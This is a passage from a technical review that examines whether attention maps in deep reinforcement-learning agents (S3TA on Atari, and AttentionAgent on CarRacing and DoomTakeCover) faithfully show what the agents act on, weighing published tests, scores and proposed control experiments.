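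A researcher could tell these explanations apart by pasting a bullet into the bright spot on one run and, on another, outside the spot at the same distance from the ship. If the ship dodges only the first bullet, a bullet entering the spot triggers the dodge. If it dodges both, the spot has no special role.

The path-scanning reading has a similar problem. In Ms. Pac-Man, the corridors contain both the ghosts and the pellets that earn points. An agent that only estimated how many points were within reach would also give weight to the corridors, without needing to compare routes.

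In their survey of claims based on saliency maps, Atrey and colleagues list the trip-wire and Pac-Man readings as explanations given without an experiment. Such readings can be wrong. Atrey's group watched saliency maps of an Amidar agent and had the impression that nearby enemies were brighter, but found no such relationship when they measured it. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proposes a systematic way to combine saliency maps across algorithms and environments, instead of relying on case studies of single agents. Even a simple count would help here, such as how often the ship moves away within a few steps after a bullet enters a bright spot, compared with after one passes elsewhere.

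### A pasted fish in Seaquest

Enemies in Atari games often appear at regular times and places, so an agent could play well by reproducing a memorised sequence of moves. Its attention maps would then be bright on enemies that had no effect on those moves. Mott and colleagues wanted to show that what the agent attends to directly influences what it does.

In Seaquest, they pasted an extra fish into the frames the agent receives. The fish came from the left at the start of an episode, which never happens in training. The agent attended to it, moved towards it, fired and turned away. The fish existed only in the frames, so the shot couldn't destroy it, and the agent turned back and fired again.

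One reviewer for NeurIPS 2019, the machine learning conference that published the paper, called this test "extremely convincing". It rules out the simplest worry, that the agent plays Seaquest from a fixed script. The second shot is particularly good evidence, because there would be no reason for a script learned in the real game to include returning to a fish that had survived a hit.

The evidence for the map itself is weaker. The current frame can reach the policy only through the four answers, so if the agent reacts to the fish, information about the fish must have passed through the attention step. This would be true of any agent with such a bottleneck, whatever its map looked like. We still don't know whether the information came from the bright cells. A head could be bright on the fish but mostly affect the value estimate, while a darker cell with a large value vector, like cell D in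 the four-cell example, made the agent fire.

Mott and colleagues describe one sequence and give no number of trials. Four control conditions would have made the test much stronger:

- **No fish.** Starting many times from the same game state without the fish would show how often the agent turns left and fires anyway.
- **A different object.** A patch of the same size and brightness, but without the shape of an enemy, would show whether the agent reacts to fish or to anything unexpected.
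- **A fish with its weights removed.** The researcher would leave the fish in the picture, set the attention weights around it to zero in all four heads, and rescale the rest. If the agent still fired, the map would be misleading.
- **Fish in many positions.** Some would land where the map stays dark. If the map is faithful, the agent should react less often to those.

The condition with the weights removed would be the most informative and also the hardest to do well. Receptive fields overlap, so each pixel lies in the fields of about 20 cells, and the weights of all of them would have to be removed. The convolutional LSTM also passes information between neighbouring cells, so the blocked area would have to grow by one cell in every direction at each step.

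Seaquest is also an awkward choice because the agent's two published scores on it differ nearly twentyfold. Mott and colleagues do not state which training run they used for the fish test. This doesn't invalidate the test, because a weak player can still react to a fish. But if they used the weaker run, the result describes an agent that had learned only part of the game.

### Cutting off the dark cells

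The second test removes the cells that look dark. Mott and colleagues set the cut-off at a threshold $t$ times the largest weight on each head's map:

$$\tilde{\mathcal{A}}_{i,j}(t) = \begin{cases} A_{i,j} & \text{if } A_{i,j} \ge t \cdot \max_{i,j} A_{i,j} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

They then rescale the remaining weights and let the trained agent play whole games. They report no loss of performance for thresholds up to 0.1. The table shows the score with a threshold of 0.1 as a percentage of the normal score, from 15 runs at each setting. The last column is an approximate 95% range, assuming the published uncertainties are standard errors.

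| Game | Score with the cut | Approximate range |
|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 88% ± 11% | 66–110% |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 89% ± 13% | 63–115% |
| Seaquest | 116% ± 29% | 58–174% |
| Space Invaders | 98% ± 12% | 74–122% |

These results are compatible with no loss, or with a loss of about a third on Breakout or Ms. Pac-Man. If the cut affects all four games equally, an average that gives more weight to the more precise results is 93%, with a standard error of 7 points. The agent therefore probably doesn't depend heavily on the dark cells, but it may depend on them modestly. More runs would have settled this with little computation, since the agent is already trained and only has to play. About 73 runs per setting would reduce the uncertainty for Breakout from 11 points to 5.

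In the four-cell example, the same cut removes cell D and lowers the answer from 0.49 to 0.09. The policy that fires above 0.3 then stops firing and its score should drop, which shows that its action depended on a dark cell. The policy that fires above 0.05 still fires and keeps its score. It should pass the test because it didn't need D, even though D supplied 82% of the original answer. The test therefore measures whether the policy needs the information that the cut removes. It doesn't require measuring the value vectors, and because the agent plays entire games with the cut in place, small losses of information can add up and show in the score.

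This test doesn't show which of the surviving cells the agent uses. After the cut, A contributes about 0.07 to the answer, B 0.02 and C nothing, although C is still visible on the map. The agent's score is the same whether it uses all three or only A. Finding out whether the bright cells matter would require removing them too, and Mott and colleagues did not report doing so. They also don't give scores for thresholds above 0.1, which would show how much of the bright area the agent can do without.

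How much weight the cut removes also depends on the shape of the map. Suppose the largest of the 540 weights is 0.10 and the others share the remaining 0.90 equally. Each of the others is then about 0.0017, below the cut-off of 0.01, so the cut removes 90% of the total weight. If a head instead spreads its weight evenly over 100 cells, each has the maximum weight and the cut removes nothing. Mott and colleagues show the distribution of weights for one frame of Ms. Pac-Man and one of Space Invaders, where some heads are sharply peaked and others more diffuse. The cut probably removed much of the weight from some heads and little from others, and a single score for the whole agent can't show that difference.

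The score also depends only on the actions, so it would not show whether a bright cell affects the value estimate but not the policy, because the value estimate isn't used to choose moves after training. Nor would it show whether the agent relied on memorised moves. The pasted fish counts against memorisation in Seaquest, but there was no similar check for the other three games.

### Comparing the heads with blur maps

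For the third test, Mott and colleagues used the blur method of Greydanus and colleagues. After more than 200 normal frames, they made one blur map for the policy and another for the value estimate. They did the same for the feedforward agent without attention and compared the results in Ms. Pac-Man.

| | Attention agent | Agent without attention |
|---|---|---|
| Blur map for the policy | Area around Pac-Man, sharper; matches one attention head | Area around Pac-Man |
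| Blur map for the value estimate | Paths further ahead; matches a different attention head | Mostly the displayed score |

They conclude that the head that looks further ahead contributes directly to the value estimate and that the masks accurately show where the agent is looking.

Mott and colleagues compare the maps by eye and don't measure their overlap. Each blur map could match any of four attention heads, and most maps of Ms. Pac-Man will be bright near Pac-Man. The blur map for the policy of the agent without attention is bright there too, and they describe its overall structure as similar. One of the attention heads would therefore have matched that map as well, at least roughly, so part of the match must come from the game.

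A better comparison would correlate each head's attention map with each blur map over many frames, then repeat this with mismatched pairs, using a map from a different frame or the other agent's blur map. The result would be evidence that the attention maps show what the agent acts on only if matched pairs agreed more than mismatched ones.

Mott and colleagues also changed the formula slightly. Greydanus and colleagues measured the change in the policy's raw outputs, because this gave sharper maps. Mott and colleagues measured the change in the action probabilities, after softmax, and otherwise computed the brightness $S_\pi$ of each point in the same way. For example, suppose a game has two actions with raw outputs of 6 and 0, and a blur lowers the 6 to 4. The probability of the first action falls from 0.998 to 0.982, and $S_\pi$ is about 0.0002. If the outputs start at 1 and 0 and the blur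 lowers the 1 to −1, the probability falls from 0.73 to 0.27 and $S_\pi$ is about 0.21, nearly 900 times as large, even though the raw output changed by 2 in both cases. Using probabilities makes sense for finding out what would change the next action, but the map is nearly blank whenever the agent is almost certain of its move, even if its confidence depends heavily on one object.

The result also gives some reason to doubt the claim that the agent plans its route. The map of the policy covers the area close to Pac-Man, while the head that follows longer paths matches the map of the value estimate. This suggests that what lies far along a corridor affects how much reward the agent expects but has little effect on its next move, as if the agent were judging how good its position is rather than choosing between routes. The test doesn't rule out planning, though. Information from a distant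 corridor could enter the policy LSTM now and affect a turn several steps later, and the test would miss this because it blurs one frame and measures the effect on one action.

Greydanus and colleagues had gone further in validating their own method, by testing it on agents for which they knew what the maps should show. They added "hint pixels" at the top of the frame, which encoded the move an expert agent would most probably make, and trained new agents to predict the expert's moves. Control agents had the same training with random hints, so they had to learn from the game itself. After 3 million frames all the agents scored at or above human level, and Greydanus and colleagues couldn't tell the two groups apart by watching them play, but the blur maps made the difference clear in Pong, Space Invaders and Breakout.

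The same experiment would work well on S3TA. An agent trained with reliable hints should have a bright spot at or very near the hint pixels, and the control agent should not. Mott and colleagues did not run a similar experiment, so it is unknown whether people could use the maps to detect an agent that plays well for the wrong reason, which is one of the main things they want the maps for.

### Routes around the map

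S3TA has several bypasses, and Mott and colleagues describe all of them as parts of the design.

| Route | What it can carry | Consequence for the map |
|---|---|---|
| Policy LSTM | 256 numbers that summarise earlier answers, actions and rewards | The agent can act on an object that is dark now |
| Previous action | The last action taken | Small; the agent can continue a sequence of moves |
| Previous reward | Whether the last move earned points | The agent can register a hit without attending to it |
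| Queries sent to the policy | What the heads were about to search for, computed from the policy LSTM | Nothing from the present frame |
| Convolutional LSTM | 27 × 20 × 128 numbers from earlier frames | The content of a bright cell may come from somewhere else |

The queries add nothing that the policy LSTM didn't already have. The previous action and reward add more, but still very little. In Space Invaders, for instance, a reward shows that a shot hit something but not where.

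The attention map for a single frame may not show everything the agent is acting on, because the policy LSTM carries information over from earlier frames. Training adjusts the agent over stretches of 50 steps, or about 3.3 seconds of play, so it can learn to use information from at least that far back. All the visual information in this memory passed through the attention step earlier, so someone watching the whole video would have seen the matching cell of the map light up when the agent took it in. They could not tell from the maps how long the agent kept it.

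The convolutional LSTM is harder to allow for, because it comes before the attention step. Its output alone has 69,120 numbers, against 256 for the policy LSTM, and no attention map covers what goes into it. The 36 pixels that a cell covers in the present frame consist of 8 + 3 × 4 = 20 from the two convolutional layers and 2 × 8 from the convolutional LSTM. Each step back in time adds another 2 × 8, so $k$ steps back the width is

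$$36 + 16k$$

A cell in the middle of the screen can therefore contain information from the full width of the frame 8 steps ago, and from its full height 11 steps (less than three-quarters of a second) ago. The main text mentions a third convolutional layer, and if the agent had one, information could probably spread further in the same time. Either way, this is only the furthest that information can spread, because a network can learn to keep its information local, and its distant inputs often have little influence.

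None of the three tests would reveal how much this route matters. The threshold test would keep information that had already moved from a dark cell into a bright one. The blur test changes only the last frame, so the convolutional LSTM still holds the object from earlier, sharp frames, and the policy LSTM may still hold its position. Blur maps and attention maps therefore both miss the effect of memory, and their agreement is not evidence that memory is unimportant.

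A researcher could measure the effect of memory directly by resetting either LSTM's state to zero mid-game and comparing the next few actions with those of an agent that kept its state. A researcher could also train the agent with hint pixels that appear briefly and are needed only some steps later. The longest delay at which the agent still follows the hints would show how long it can act on something its map no longer marks.

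### What later researchers have checked

Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the fish, threshold or blur test on this agent. Lovering rebuilt the architecture but reported no test of the maps.

*Pay Attention to What and Where?* (Pham and Cangelosi, 2025) takes the most detailed outside look at the maps, comparing the videos of S3TA with those of Pham and Cangelosi's own agent. They report that the bright areas are often displaced from the objects. In Space Invaders, one head's map is bright to the upper left of the enemies and another's to the lower left. In River Raid, where the player flies a plane and has to collect fuel, one head's map is bright to the left of a fuel tank, and another's has several bright spots around it. They also object that the heads have no fixed roles, because the player's character appears on the third head's map in Space Invaders and on the first head's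 map in River Raid.

They attribute the displacement to the overlapping filters of the image network. This is plausible because a cell's receptive field is large enough for it to contain information about an object up to 18 pixels from its centre, more than two cells away, and training gives the agent no incentive to keep an object's information in the cell that lies over it. A displaced map can therefore be faithful, in the sense that the agent uses the bright cell, and still lead an observer to the wrong object. The convolutional LSTM could cause the same effect by moving information between cells, and the videos alone aren't enough to distinguish the two causes.

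Other maps look close to random to Pham and Cangelosi. On their project page, *pay attention to windows*, they give four examples from games where they say S3TA performs well: Boxing (743.6% of the human level), Crazy Climber (643.9%), Ice Hockey (64.1%) and Chopper Command (12.3%). Only the Boxing and Crazy Climber scores support that description. In Chopper Command the agent had barely learned to play. An unreadable map may accurately represent such an agent, which would partly answer the reviewer who asked if the maps explain the agent's failures, but it wouldn't help anyone find out what went wrong.

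In Boxing and Crazy Climber the agent plays far better than a human with maps that Pham and Cangelosi can't interpret. They judged the maps by eye and have a competing design, though the project page lists recognisable links between map and objects in Pong, Road Runner, Space Invaders and Hero. Their finding still shows how selective the original examples were, because Mott and colleagues tested their maps only on games where they also found them easy to read. The threshold test would be more demanding on a game the agent plays well with an unreadable map. If the score held up there, the map would be faithful without being plausible, and people would have to work out what the agent was using.

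Such tests need the trained agent, not just a video of it. Pham and Cangelosi compare scores on only six games, citing the lack of open-source code for S3TA and the cost of training. The agent's memory also complicates the tests. Atrey and colleagues warn that their method of changing the game state doesn't work well for repeated interventions on an agent with recurrent layers, because the agent can remember earlier changes. To avoid this, a researcher can save the game and both LSTM states, make a single change, record what the agent does, and restore everything before the next change.

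## The evolved agent that sees only ten patches

The 2019 agent's maps are hard to rely on because soft attention lets every cell contribute something, and the layers below the attention step mix information from different parts of the screen. Tang, Nguyen and Ha avoided both problems in *Neuroevolution of Self-Interpretable Agents* (2020). Their agent, AttentionAgent, cuts each frame into small patches, selects ten and discards the rest. They describe its policy as "directly interpretable in pixel space".

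The agent was trained on two games. In CarRacing, it sees a car from above and drives it round a randomly generated track. It loses 0.1 points per step and earns 1000/n points for each of the track's n tiles it visits. An episode lasts at most 1,000 steps, and an average above 900 over 100 episodes counts as solving the game. In DoomTakeCover, based on the first-person shooter Doom, monsters launch fireballs from across a room and the agent steps left or right to dodge them. It earns one point for each step it survives, up to 2,100, and an average above 750 counts as solving the game.

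### From 529 patches to 20 numbers

The agent shrinks each colour frame to 96 by 96 pixels. A 7 by 7 pixel window slides over the frame 4 pixels at a time, so neighbouring patches overlap by 3 pixels. The window has 23 positions in each direction, which gives 23 × 23 = 529 patches. With three colour channels, each patch is a list of 7 × 7 × 3 = 147 numbers.

AttentionAgent has no convolutional network. Two linear layers turn each patch directly into a key and a query of four numbers each. The agent takes the inner product of every patch's key with every patch's query and applies softmax along each row:

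$$A = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{(XW_k)(XW_q)^\top}{\sqrt{147}}\right)$$

Here $X$ is the table of 529 patches with 147 numbers each, and $W_k$ and $W_q$ hold the learned weights of the two layers. The matrix $A$ has 529 rows and 529 columns, and each row adds up to 1. Tang and colleagues compare this to an election. Patch $i$ has one vote, which it divides among all 529 patches, itself included, and row $i$ lists the shares. Adding up column $j$ gives the total that patch $j$ receives, called its importance:

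$$I_j = \sum_{i=1}^{529} A_{i,j}$$

AttentionAgent then sorts the patches by importance, keeps the top ten and looks up the coordinates of their centres. It skips the step in which ordinary self-attention would use the matrix to blend the patches' contents. The two coordinates of each centre, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, make 20 numbers, which are the controller's only input. The controller is an LSTM with 16 units, and a final layer turns its output into an action.

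An example frame with only four patches shows how the voting works. Two of the patches are identical pieces of grass, and the agent keeps one of the four.

| Voter | Share to grass 1 | Share to grass 2 | Share to road marker | Share to sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grass 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Grass 2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Road marker | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Sign | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
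| Importance | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 1.3 |

The road marker wins with 1.5, and the controller receives its coordinates and nothing else.

### 3,667 parameters and an evolution strategy

The agent is tiny, and its parameter count follows from the steps above. *Neuroevolution of Self-Attention Over Proto-Objects* (Pinto and Tavares, 2025) lists the controller's two parts separately.

| Part | Calculation | Parameters |
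|---|---|---|
| Key layer | 147 × 4 + 4 | 592 |
| Query layer | 147 × 4 + 4 | 592 |
| LSTM | 4 × (20 × 16 + 16 × 16 + 2 × 16) | 2,432 |
| Output layer | 16 × 3 + 3 | 51 |
| Total | | 3,667 |

Tang and colleagues claim "at least 1000x fewer parameters than existing methods". This is true for the largest systems they compare, which have 4,733,485 parameters, about 1,290 times as many as their agent. But their conventional baseline has 445,955, about 120 times as many.

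Gradient descent can't train the attention part of this agent. A small change to a key or query weight usually leaves the patch ranking unchanged, so the ten coordinates and the action stay the same. When the change does swap the tenth and eleventh patches, a coordinate jumps from one place on the screen to another. The slope is zero almost everywhere and undefined at the jumps, so it can't be used to adjust the weights. Sorokin and colleagues faced a similar problem with their hard attention, and worked around it by using REINFORCE and starting from a trained soft-attention agent.

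Tang and colleagues instead used an evolution strategy, a method that needs only the score each version of the agent achieves. Theirs is CMA-ES (covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy). In the notation of *Maximum Likelihood-based Online Adaptation of Hyper-parameters in CMA-ES* (2014), each generation draws candidates $x_k$ from a bell-shaped distribution over all the parameters at once:

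$$x_k \sim \mathcal{N}(m, \sigma^2 C)$$

The mean $m$ is the current best guess, the step size $\sigma$ sets how far the candidates spread, and the covariance matrix $C$ records which parameters should vary together. *Investigation of Algorithms for Highly Nonlinear Model Fitting on Big Datasets* (2017) divides the loop into four steps: draw a population, keep the fittest candidates and combine them, adjust $\sigma$, and update $C$. The distribution therefore moves towards the candidates that did well and stretches in the directions that helped.

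The agent has to be small to keep the covariance matrix manageable. For 3,667 parameters, the matrix has about 6.7 million distinct entries, which a computer handles easily. For the conventional baseline, it would have about 99 billion, so few researchers use CMA-ES on agents that learn from images. Tang and colleagues could use it because their agent needs only 1,184 attention parameters to generate a 529-by-529 attention matrix for every frame.

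Although the network is small, training it takes many episodes. Each generation has 256 candidates, and in CarRacing each candidate drives 16 episodes, which makes 4,096 episodes per generation. Pinto and Tavares report that the original experiments ran for 2,000 generations, or about 8 million episodes.

### What the ten white squares guarantee

Tang and colleagues draw the ten patches as white squares over the frame. This map is a stricter record of what the controller receives than any soft attention map, because a discarded patch contributes nothing. It therefore has no counterpart to cell D, the dark cell that supplied most of the answer in the four-cell example. Each patch also depends only on its own 7-by-7 square of pixels, whereas a cell in the usual Atari network depends on a 36-by-36 square. The ten squares cover at most 490 pixels, about 5% of the frame. Ten positions out of 529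 can encode only about 90 bits, so very little information passes from each frame to the controller.

The map also depends only on the current frame. The interactive version of *Neuroevolution of Self-Interpretable Agents* describes the attention as "bottom-up", with no feedback from the controller. Unlike in S3TA, the same image always produces the same ten squares, so a researcher can find out why a square was chosen by examining the image and 1,184 weights.

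As in the earlier recurrent agents, the controller's LSTM carries information over from past frames, so an action may depend on squares that were on the map several frames ago but are not on it now.

Three further limits concern the current frame. The first is that patches left off the map help decide which patches are on it. Tang and Ha (2020) write in *Using Selective Attention in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, a blog post about the work, that the agent "makes decisions solely on these patches, ignoring the rest". This is true only of the controller, because all 529 patches vote on which ones are selected. Suppose someone repaints the grass in the four-patch example, so that each grass patch now gives 0.3 to the road marker and 0.5 to the sign. The marker's importance falls to 1.1 and the sign's rises to 1.7, so the controller receives the coordinates of the sign. Neither grass patch was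 on the map before or after the repainting, but the change in their votes changed which patch was selected. In CarRacing the plain background may have most of the votes. If 400 of the 529 patches show grass, they hold three-quarters of the total and vote almost identically.

The controller also never receives the contents of a patch, so a fireball and a piece of wall with the same centre give it the same two numbers. Tang and colleagues were surprised that the agent could play on positions alone, and they attribute this to training the two parts together. Pinto and Tavares call the result an implicit agreement, in which attention always selects the same kind of thing, so the controller doesn't need to identify it. In support, Tang and colleagues collected the most important patches from 20 test episodes. The highest-ranked ones showed the red and white markers at turns in CarRacing and fire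 in DoomTakeCover, while patches with almost no importance were mostly featureless. This is good evidence that the attention step sorts patches by content. But a person looking at the map sees a fireball under a white square, while the controller receives only the patch's position.

AttentionAgent's policy doesn't receive the contents of the selected patches, but this is a design choice rather than a consequence of selecting patches. The paper lists alternatives, including passing on a patch's colour histogram or the output of a convolutional network centred on it. *Unsupervised Salient Patch Selection for Data-Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, published in 2024, describes an Atari agent that passes its selected patches through a transformer layer, so their contents reach the policy. The agent also keeps more of the frame, up to 20% of the patches in Seaquest and 35% in Frostbite, compared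 with 1.9% for AttentionAgent.

The last limit is that the brightness of the squares can be mistaken for influence on the action. Tang and colleagues draw more important patches in a more opaque white, but the agent uses the importance values only to sort the patches and then discards them. At most, the controller receives the ranking, through the order of the patches in the list. The LSTM has separate weights for each place in that list, so the faintest square may change the steering more than the brightest. Ten equally bright squares, numbered by rank, would show more accurately what the controller receives.

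### Scores on the two games

| Method | CarRacing | DoomTakeCover |
|---|---|---|
| Score needed to solve the game | 900 | 750 |
| World model | 906 ± 21 | 1092 ± 556 |
| Genetic algorithm | 903 ± 73 | – |
| Deep Innovation Protection | – | 824 ± 492 |
| PPO | 865 ± 159 | – |
| AttentionAgent | 914 ± 15 | 1125 ± 589 |

The world model first learns to compress frames and predict what comes next, then trains a small controller on the compressed frames. The genetic algorithm evolves all parts of the same kind of network together, and Deep Innovation Protection is a variant that preserves diversity in the population. PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a widely used gradient method, is the conventional baseline and uses a convolutional network.

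Tang and colleagues say that their agent outperformed the existing methods. The figures after ± are standard deviations over 100 test episodes, so the standard errors of the averages are a tenth as large. In CarRacing, the lead of 8 points over the world model is about three standard errors and probably real for these particular agents. In DoomTakeCover, the lead is 33 points with a standard error of about 81, which is too small a lead to distinguish the two. The figures also don't include variation between training runs, and the same method can evolve a better or worse agent each time.

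Pinto and Tavares independently retrained the patch agent with half the population, half the generations and 8 episodes per candidate, which in CarRacing is an eighth of the original play. It scored 888.69 ± 5.84 in CarRacing and 959.27 ± 58.85 in DoomTakeCover (95% confidence intervals over 400 test runs). The CarRacing score falls just short of solving the game. Given that the agent had less training, these results support the claim that ten coordinates are enough to play both games well.

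### Altered environments

A bottleneck that excludes irrelevant detail should make an agent robust when that detail changes. To test this, Tang and colleagues altered the games after training and let the agents play without further learning. In CarRacing they shifted the colours of the road and grass at random, put black bars down both sides of the screen, or added a red blob at a fixed position relative to the car. In DoomTakeCover they raised the walls, changed the floor's texture, or placed a blue blob with text near the top of the screen.

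| Environment | AttentionAgent | World model | Genetic algorithm | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CarRacing, unaltered | 914 ± 15 | 901 ± 37 | 859 ± 79 | 865 ± 159 |
| Shifted colours | 866 ± 112 | 655 ± 353 | 442 ± 362 | 505 ± 464 |
| Black bars | 900 ± 35 | 166 ± 137 | 675 ± 254 | 615 ± 217 |
| Red blob | 898 ± 53 | 446 ± 299 | 833 ± 135 | 855 ± 172 |
| DoomTakeCover, unaltered | 1125 ± 589 | 959 ± 564 | – | – |
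| Higher walls | 934 ± 560 | 243 ± 104 | – | – |
| Other floor texture | 1120 ± 613 | 218 ± 69 | – | – |
| Text near the top | 1035 ± 627 | 240 ± 63 | – | – |

AttentionAgent kept at least 83% of its score in every case, while the world model lost more than half of its score in five cases out of six. Tang and colleagues conclude that their agent "generalizes well to all modifications while the baselines fail". That is too strong for the red blob, where PPO lost 10 points, AttentionAgent 16 and the genetic algorithm 26. In DoomTakeCover the world model is the only rival, so we can't tell from those results whether attention helped or the world model was weak. Tang and colleagues suggest that the world model is weak because its compressed description has to be good enough to reconstruct the whole picture, so it includes walls and floors, and changing them misleads the controller.

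In their conclusion, they acknowledge that the modifications were "catered to attention-based methods". They add that they did not change the objects that matter to the task, and that their agent might do as badly as the others or worse if they had.

The controller's only input from the frame is the ten patch coordinates, so an alteration that leaves them unchanged can't change the action. A stable score after a mild change to the background therefore suggests that the selection step still picks useful patches, but it doesn't show which of the ten the controller uses.

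### Two lanes and a cat

Larger changes break the selection. Tang and colleagues added a second lane beside the real one, with a different blue value. The squares moved to the false lane, and the car crossed over and drove on it.

The design helps explain this failure. Tang and colleagues left out the position codes that attention networks usually have, so a patch's importance depends on how it and the other patches look, not on where it is. The car stays at the same place on the screen, which a person would use to choose the nearer lane. The attention step can't do this, and because it gets no feedback from the controller, it also has no record of which lane the car has been following. The controller receives the patches' positions and could in principle ignore those on the far side, but training never rewarded it for doing so.

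The agent also failed when Tang and colleagues replaced the grass with videos. With one video, the car stopped, and the patches the agent selected were on a cat with a white belly. With footage of a fighting game, the selected patches were on the fighters.

Tang and Ha later measured this failure with four still backgrounds in *The Sensory Neuron as a Transformer* (2021). They also tested adding a layer before the attention step, using either NetRand, a technique for helping agents generalise, or their own AttentionNeuron layer, which blends all the patches before the selection.

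| Agent | Training background | KOF | Mt. Fuji | Ukiyoe | DS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttentionAgent | 901 ± 54 | −81 ± 4 | −57 ± 38 | −107 ± 50 | −56 ± 23 |
| With NetRand | 885 ± 64 | −51 ± 14 | 709 ± 94 | 656 ± 131 | 122 ± 134 |
| With AttentionNeuron | 801 ± 147 | 646 ± 189 | 503 ± 152 | 661 ± 140 | 171 ± 146 |

A car that stood still for a whole episode would lose 100 points to the step penalty, so AttentionAgent barely followed the road on any of the new backgrounds.

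A viewer who sees the squares on the cat or on the false lane understands at once why the car went wrong, which is the sort of help a reviewer had asked for from the 2019 agent's maps. The squares don't show why the agent selected the patches on the cat. Explaining that would require the votes, and the new background had changed both the patches being voted on and most of the patches casting votes.

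The AttentionNeuron remedy also weakens the map as an explanation. That layer turns 256 patches from four stacked frames into 1,024 codes, each a weighted blend of all the patches, and hard attention then selects ten codes. Because a code no longer corresponds to one place on the screen, showing where the agent is looking requires soft attention weights again, and patches that appear dark on the map can still contribute. The resulting pictures show the highest weights on the road's edges, on both the original background and a new one. That is plausible, but the original agent's strict guarantee doesn't extend to it.

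*Optimizing Sensory Neurons* (Muzaffar, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) kept this two-layer design and changed how it computes the keys. After 800 generations, the new version scored 827 ± 34 in CarRacing, against 383 ± 184 for the earlier design at the same point. The paper studied how fast the agent learns and did not test its attention maps.

### Driving by the noise

Tang and colleagues then replaced the grass with random noise. The agent trained on the normal game scored −58 ± 12. They also trained agents from scratch on the noisy version, with different numbers of patches.

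| Patches selected | Score on the noise background |
|---|---|
| 5 | 452 ± 210 |
| 10 | 577 ± 243 |
| 20 | 660 ± 259 |

These agents drove part of the track, although their squares were always on the noise rather than the road. Tang and colleagues had tried using fewer patches, hoping to force the squares onto the road, but even with only five, all the squares were on the noise. Raising the number to 20 or 30 improved the driving.

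The interactive version of the paper and the blog post give closely related explanations. According to the interactive version, the controller appears to have learned to avoid the selected locations. The blog post suggests that it estimates where the lane is from the number of selected patches on the left and on the right. If all the patches fall on noise, the road runs through the gap between them. When the road bends left, less noise remains on the left and more on the right, so the balance of patches shifts to the right.

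This would also explain the effect of the number of patches. Suppose the patches fall at random over the noise and the road runs up the middle, so each patch is equally likely to land on either side. The controller's estimate of the share on the left would then have a standard error of $\sqrt{0.25/K}$ for $K$ patches, which is 0.22 with 5, 0.16 with 10 and 0.11 with 20. More patches would therefore locate the road more precisely. This is only an illustration, because the real patches may not fall at random, and nobody appears to have tested either explanation. The agents may also have learned to steer left by habit, since the car always goes round the loop anticlockwise, but a fixed habit would not obviously improve with more patches.

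It is less clear why the attention never switched to the road. Pinto and Tavares point out that linear layers can't pick out midrange values such as greys, which is why they added a nonlinearity to the layers in their own agent. A patch's importance is a sum of exponentials of linear measurements of the patch, and such a sum is largest at extremes. If a patch's measurements are an average of other patches' measurements, at least one of those others scores as high or higher. A grey road in the middle of the noise's range would therefore score lower than some darker or lighter noise patches. This may not be the whole explanation, because if the road is clearly darker or lighter than the noise is on average, a layer that averaged over the whole patch could still tell them apart.

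Evolution may also have got stuck on an early attention strategy. Pinto and Tavares found that agents of this kind tend to settle on one strategy early, because the controller adapts to it and any change to the attention then disrupts the controller. For example, an agent that has learned to steer away from the patches it attends to would crash if a mutation moved those patches onto the road.

The noise agent's map correctly records what the controller received, which was those ten positions and nothing else from the frame. But it is close to the reverse of the truth about what the agent was driving by. The road determined where the car went because it was the one region without squares. A viewer who assumed that the squares marked what mattered would conclude that meaningless dots were distracting the agent, which would not explain how it scored 577.

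The ten positions can thus carry information about parts of the frame in which no square lies, and that information need not be noise. Pinto and Tavares built an agent that divides the frame into regions of uniform colour and passes on the centre of one. In CarRacing it learned to select the smaller region of grass, which usually lies in the direction the car has to turn, and it scored 910.39 ± 1.28. Its map would highlight grass in every frame, even though the agent drives better than the rerun patch agent, whose squares are mostly on the road's edge.

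Attention over patches doesn't reliably produce focused maps on ordinary tasks either. *Gaze on the Prize* (2025) compared forms of attention in agents that control simulated robots. Patch attention sped up learning in five of six tasks but did worse than no attention in the sixth, and it was scattered over several regions.

### Fireballs and the status panel

In DoomTakeCover the squares cover fireballs and monsters, as a person would expect. They also cover the status panel at the bottom of the screen, especially the portrait in its middle, which has no obvious bearing on dodging. Tang and colleagues suspect that the controller uses these patches as reference points to estimate its distance to the fireballs, because its input consists of positions.

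The problem with this idea is that the panel doesn't move, so its patches always have the same coordinates. If they also keep the same ranks, they give the LSTM constants, and an LSTM already has adjustable constants. It could compute how far a fireball is from the middle of the screen without receiving the middle as an input.

Another possibility is that the agent puts its spare patches on the panel. It has to select exactly ten patches on every frame, even when fewer are worth selecting, and a fixed spot is a harmless place for the rest. Similarly, the one-region agent of Pinto and Tavares selects walls when there are no fireballs on the screen. If this explanation is right, the number of patches that leave the panel might even show how many are needed elsewhere. Covering the panel with a black strip and measuring the score would show whether the agent needs it, but not which of these explanations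 is right. None of the published tests altered the panel.

It is also uncertain whether the patch agent uses the fireballs. Pinto and Tavares's one-region agent ignores them. It selects the rightmost monster and moves left and right in a steady rhythm, which works because the monsters aim at where the player is standing when they fire. It scored 930.68 ± 57.19, not significantly different from the patch agent's 959.27 ± 58.85, so Pinto and Tavares suggest that the patch agent's LSTM may also rely mainly on periodic movement and disregard the fireballs' coordinates. The suggestion is reasonable, but similar scores are weak evidence of similar strategies, and a version of their own agent that selects ten regions scored higher, at 1192.82 ± 75.26, and seemed more responsive to fireballs. The squares on the fireballs can't refute the suggestion, because they show what the controller receives,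 not how it uses that input.

This would be unusually easy to test. Only the sorting step is hard to differentiate. The controller after it is a smooth function of its 20 inputs, so a researcher could calculate directly how much each coordinate affects the next action. To capture effects that build up over several frames, the researcher could also swap the fireball patches' coordinates for ones from a different moment and let the agent play on. If it survived as long as before, the fireballs on the map would play no part in its dodging. Tang and colleagues released their code, so the obstacles that have kept others from testing the 2019 agent don't apply, but nobody appears to have published either experiment.

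## Attention masks added to a standard Atari network, and the comparison with human gaze

S3TA and AttentionAgent are separate architectures, so getting their attention maps requires replacing an existing Atari agent. It takes less work to keep the standard network and insert a small module between the image network and the layers that choose the action. The module computes one number for each cell of the feature grid and multiplies the cell's vector by it. These numbers form a mask, which also serves as the attention map.

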